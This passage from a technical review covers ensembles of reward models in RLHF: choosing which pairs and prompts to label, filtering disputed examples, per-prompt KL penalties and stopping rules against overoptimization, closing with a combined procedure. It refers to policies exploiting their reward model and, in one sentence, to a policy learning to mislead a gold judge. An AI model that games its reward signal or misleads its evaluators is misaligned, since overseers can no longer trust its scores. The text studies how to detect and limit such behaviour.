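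Xu and colleagues also used the judge during reinforcement learning. The policy generated four responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage was its average reward gap over the other three. Where the reward model was uncertain about a pair, the judge's verdict replaced the predicted gap with a large one, or with zero for a tie. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the trained policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge compared the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it compared a similar number of random pairs. The differences on two other tests were also small, and random selection scored higher in one comparison.

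### Choosing what to label

A label can also improve the reward models or the policy for later prompts, which is the aim of active learning. Gleave and Irving found no benefit from labeling the comparisons their ensemble disagreed on most. In newer experiments, using disagreement to choose prompts has looked more promising than using it to choose which two responses to compare.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, had the current policy write 20 responses to each prompt and let each reward model in an ensemble vote for its favorite. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the votes,

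−Σ p_j log p_j

where p_j is the share of models that vote for response j. With five models, this is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.67 for a 3–2 split and 1.61 if every model picks a different response. An automatic threshold split each batch into prompts with high and low disagreement. An "oracle", a fixed reward model that stood in for people, labeled a pair for each high-disagreement prompt. The ensemble's average prediction supplied the labels for the rest. Both kinds of label trained the policy, but only the oracle's labels trained the ensemble, so that it would not learn from its own guesses.

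On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy reached a length-adjusted win rate of 15.3% with 31,500 oracle labels. The closest competing method reached 14.2% with 45,300 labels. Two Llama policies roughly tied with that method while using 33% and 40% fewer labels. When Singhal and colleagues sent random prompts to the oracle instead, the smaller Llama policy's win rate, averaged over three seeds, was lower at every label budget. Choosing prompts by disagreement therefore helped, though the oracle also judged this last comparison.

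The design is weak on prompts where the ensemble agrees. For these, it selects the pair that the ensemble ranks most confidently and trains the policy on that ranking, with no outside check. The policy would therefore learn any error the models share, such as a preference for answers without drug warnings.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, labeled one pair for every prompt and varied how they chose the pair. Thirty language models wrote the responses, and another language model supplied the labels. They then trained a policy and a separate reward model on each resulting dataset. The gains over the starting model, in percentage points, were:

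| Pair chosen for labeling | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain preference | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model as noise. By that standard, labeling the most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than labeling random pairs, and a reward model that was no better. They suggest that pairs with a clear difference in quality give a cleaner training signal than pairs of similarly good answers. An uncertain pair may still be worth labeling if the developer has to choose between those two answers, but it isn't necessarily a good training example.

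Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a more negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They chose prompts on which the policy's output was most unpredictable, then pairs with the largest reward gap according to the policy itself. With policies of up to 7 billion parameters, this gave no consistent gain over random pairs, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. It helped with one fragile policy, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. When they trained Gemma for harmlessness on random pairs, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 points under one judge and 12 under another, because some runs collapsed. With the selected pairs, accuracy hardly changed. The experiment didn't use an ensemble, so it doesn't contradict the results of Singhal and colleagues, but it shows why any selection method needs to be compared with random selection.

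*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a guarantee on the number of labels its method needs, and reports that the method achieves better reward-model accuracy and best-of-n selection than existing methods.

A developer also has to decide whom to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a budget for human feedback among types of users. If a disputed prompt mainly affects a minority, labels from the majority may make the models agree without revealing what that minority wants.

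### Dropping disputed examples

Filtering requires no extra labels, but its effect depends on how it's done. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) trains an ensemble on different splits of the data and sets the reward to zero when the spread of the scores passes a threshold. This can have a different effect from dropping the example. Suppose four responses score 8, 9, 10 and 20, and the models disagree about the last one. Dropping it leaves an average of 9, so training discourages the response that scored 8. Setting its reward to zero lowers the average of the four to 6.75, so training encourages the response that scored 8. If most rewards were negative, a reward of zero would favor the disputed response.

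Singhal and colleagues tested a different filter, which drops pairs that the models consider close to evenly matched, roughly those with preference probabilities between 29% and 71%. Removing the filter made only a small difference, late in training. Because this result is about near-ties, it provides little evidence about the effect of dropping pairs for which one model predicts 10% and another 90%.

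Filtering can also remove the cases that matter most. In the example with 10,000 prompts, dropping every disputed prompt from the policy's training would remove 24% of the high-stakes prompts, such as drug questions, but only 11% of the others, such as requests for toasts.

### Holding the policy back

Dropping a prompt removes the KL penalty on it as well as the reward, so training on other prompts can still change the policy's answers to it. An alternative is to keep the prompt and raise its penalty, by giving each prompt x its own weight β(x). If two answers' scores differ by 1.5, optimization multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by more than three million when the weight is 0.1, but by only 1.16 when it is 10. As β(x) grows, the policy approaches the reference policy, so falling back to the reference policy is the extreme case. All responses to a prompt have the same β(x), so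 the arbitrary constant in the scores still cancels.

The closest evidence comes from the experiments of Banerjee and colleagues, who weighted the penalty separately for each response instead of each prompt.

Whether to hold back depends on what the developer gives up. Suppose that optimizing in the right direction gains 1 and optimizing in the wrong direction loses L. Proceeding is better on average when

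(1 − p) · 1 > p · L

This holds only if L is less than 2.3 when the chance of error is 30%, or less than about 32 when it is 3%. Falling back to the reference policy also preserves that policy's faults. For example, it might leave out a necessary drug warning in 60% of its answers. Instead of falling back, a system already in use could refer the person to a pharmacist.

### Stopping the run

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked for overoptimization with two reward models trained on separate halves of their data. They trained policies against one model and watched for a gap between its scores and the other's. With 52-billion-parameter reward models, the two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the other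 model did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Bai and colleagues warned that the test wasn't conclusive, because both models might fail in the same way.

Later studies use the same check with best-of-n selection, to compare types of reward model rather than to stop a run. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) trained two models on separate sets of 10,000 examples, selected responses with one and measured the gap between the two models' scores. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) ran a similar test and found that the gap depended heavily on the data. On HH-RLHF it appeared only when n was high, while on SHP, another preference dataset, it was already substantial when n was about four.

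A growing gap doesn't by itself mean the run should stop. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, increasing n from 16 to 1,000 widened the gap from 0.62 to 1.15, while true quality rose from 1.25 to 2.29. A limit of 1.0 on the gap would have stopped useful optimization. A sustained fall in the second model's score is a better reason to stop, but it can come too late or not at all. Scores from the gold judge used by Liu and colleagues kept rising while the policy was learning to mislead it.

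*EvalStop* (2026) replaces the second reward model with an evaluation of the policy on actual tasks. It stops a run after a set number of consecutive declines in the evaluation score and keeps the best saved version. In simulations, it stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs early. The failing runs were modeled on the results of Gao and colleagues. Because all the training curves were simulated, they may be smoother or more regular than real ones.

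Requiring several declines in a row only partly protects against noise. If quality is flat and the measurements vary independently, any four successive measurements have a 1 in 24 chance of showing three straight declines. A long run contains many such groups of four, so the developer should also require the total decline to exceed the measurement error.

### Seeking disagreement and avoiding it

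Some training methods reward disagreement instead of penalizing it. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) trains drones to perform stunts and adds a bonus where an ensemble of reward models disagrees, so that the policy tries maneuvers whose reward is uncertain. People then compare some of the results, and the reward models learn from their answers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) similarly uses uncertainty to choose which language model responses people compare.

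Rewarding disagreement and penalizing it serve different purposes. Suppose one answer has an average score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0, and another has an average of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. For normally distributed scores at β = 1, the optimistic formula from Hahami and colleagues gives the first answer 3.0 and the pessimistic one gives it −1.0, while the second answer stays close to 1.5 under both. Showing the first answer to a paid rater makes sense, because the rater may discover that it is excellent and a bad answer does little harm. Giving it to someone with a medical question is riskier, and the developer may never hear how it turned out. Without new labels, a bonus for disagreement would only push the policy toward responses that the models can't score reliably.

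GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose spreading the policy's answers across the plausible reward functions. Their method draws n responses and one reward function R at random, then gives the group credit for its best response:

E[max(R(x, y_1), …, R(x, y_n))]

Suppose one plausible reward function gives 1 to a formal wedding toast and 0 to a funny one, and an equally plausible function does the reverse. With n = 2, a policy that always writes formal toasts gets an average reward of 0.5. A policy that writes each kind half the time gets 0.75, because half of its pairs include both. If the function that rewards formal toasts has a 70% chance of being right, the best policy writes formal toasts 70% of the time, whereas maximizing the ordinary average reward would mean always writing them. GX-Chen and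 colleagues prove that for any number of equally likely reward functions that each reward a single different response, the best policy produces all of those responses equally often.

This works well when someone can look at several toasts and pick one, but poorly for a drug question on which two reward models favor opposite answers. Each person usually sees only one answer, so half of them would get the wrong one. The formula gives credit for the best of n responses even if nobody can tell which one is best.

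### A combined procedure

These methods can work together. The evidence for the individual steps varies:

1. Choose several reward models with similar held-out accuracy but different pretraining, preference data or raters. Keep one of them out of training, to monitor the run. Eisenstein and colleagues tested the benefit of different pretraining seeds, and Bai and colleagues tested monitoring with a second model.
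2. Have every model score the same responses, and subtract each model's average for the prompt. This follows from the Bradley–Terry formula and needs no experiment.
3. Draw fresh responses from the current policy and record the decision flips and the cross-model regret. Singhal and colleagues tested a measure of split votes on fresh responses during training. Using regret to decide when to ask is a proposal.
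4. Have people with relevant knowledge rate the cost of an error on each kind of prompt before they see any scores. This is a proposal, and none of the routing or labeling experiments above weights cases by harm.
5. Label a random sample of disputed and undisputed cases, estimate the error rate in each group, and apply the ask-or-proceed rule. Xu and colleagues tested uncertainty thresholds, but basing them on the cost of errors is a proposal.
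6. Where a label would be worthwhile but isn't available, raise the KL penalty for the prompt or fall back to a safe response. The per-response penalty tested by Banerjee and colleagues gives this step some indirect support.
7. Reserve part of the label budget for undisputed cases, chosen at random and with extra weight on high-stakes prompts. This is a proposal, and it is the only step that looks for shared errors where the models give no warning.
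8. Stop if the monitoring model's score or an outside evaluation falls repeatedly by more than the measurement error. The outside evaluation matters more because it is less likely to share the models' errors. The evidence for this stopping rule comes from simulations.
9. As the policy changes, collect new labels on its responses, retrain the reward models and estimate the error rates again. Bai and colleagues tested the retraining.

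For step 5, the confident-true and confident-false rates in *RewardUQ* must be converted into the chance of error when the model is confident and when it is unsure. Suppose a model is confident and right on 40% of pairs, confident and wrong on 5%, unsure but right on 35%, and unsure and wrong on 20%. Its chance of error is 5/45, or 11%, when it is confident and 20/55, or 36%, when it is unsure. The developer should ask only about the unsure cases if an error costs 5 times as much as a label, but about the confident cases too if an error costs 10 times as much.

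The evidence for step 9 includes a controlled comparison by Bai and colleagues. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from their original data and another on the same number, divided equally among the original data, responses selected by earlier reward models, and responses from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. People clearly preferred the policy trained against the second model. But even a reward model trained on all the data was only 67% accurate on comparisons from the trained policies, compared with 74% on the original ones. Error rates measured at the start of a run may therefore be too low later on.

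An experiment could compare the whole procedure with a simpler one that uses the same number of labels on random responses from the current policy. Experts who had supplied none of those labels would then judge both resulting policies, with each error weighted by the harm it would cause. Random sampling would also include some high-stakes cases where the reward models agree, so the simpler procedure could do better than one that collects labels only where they disagree.
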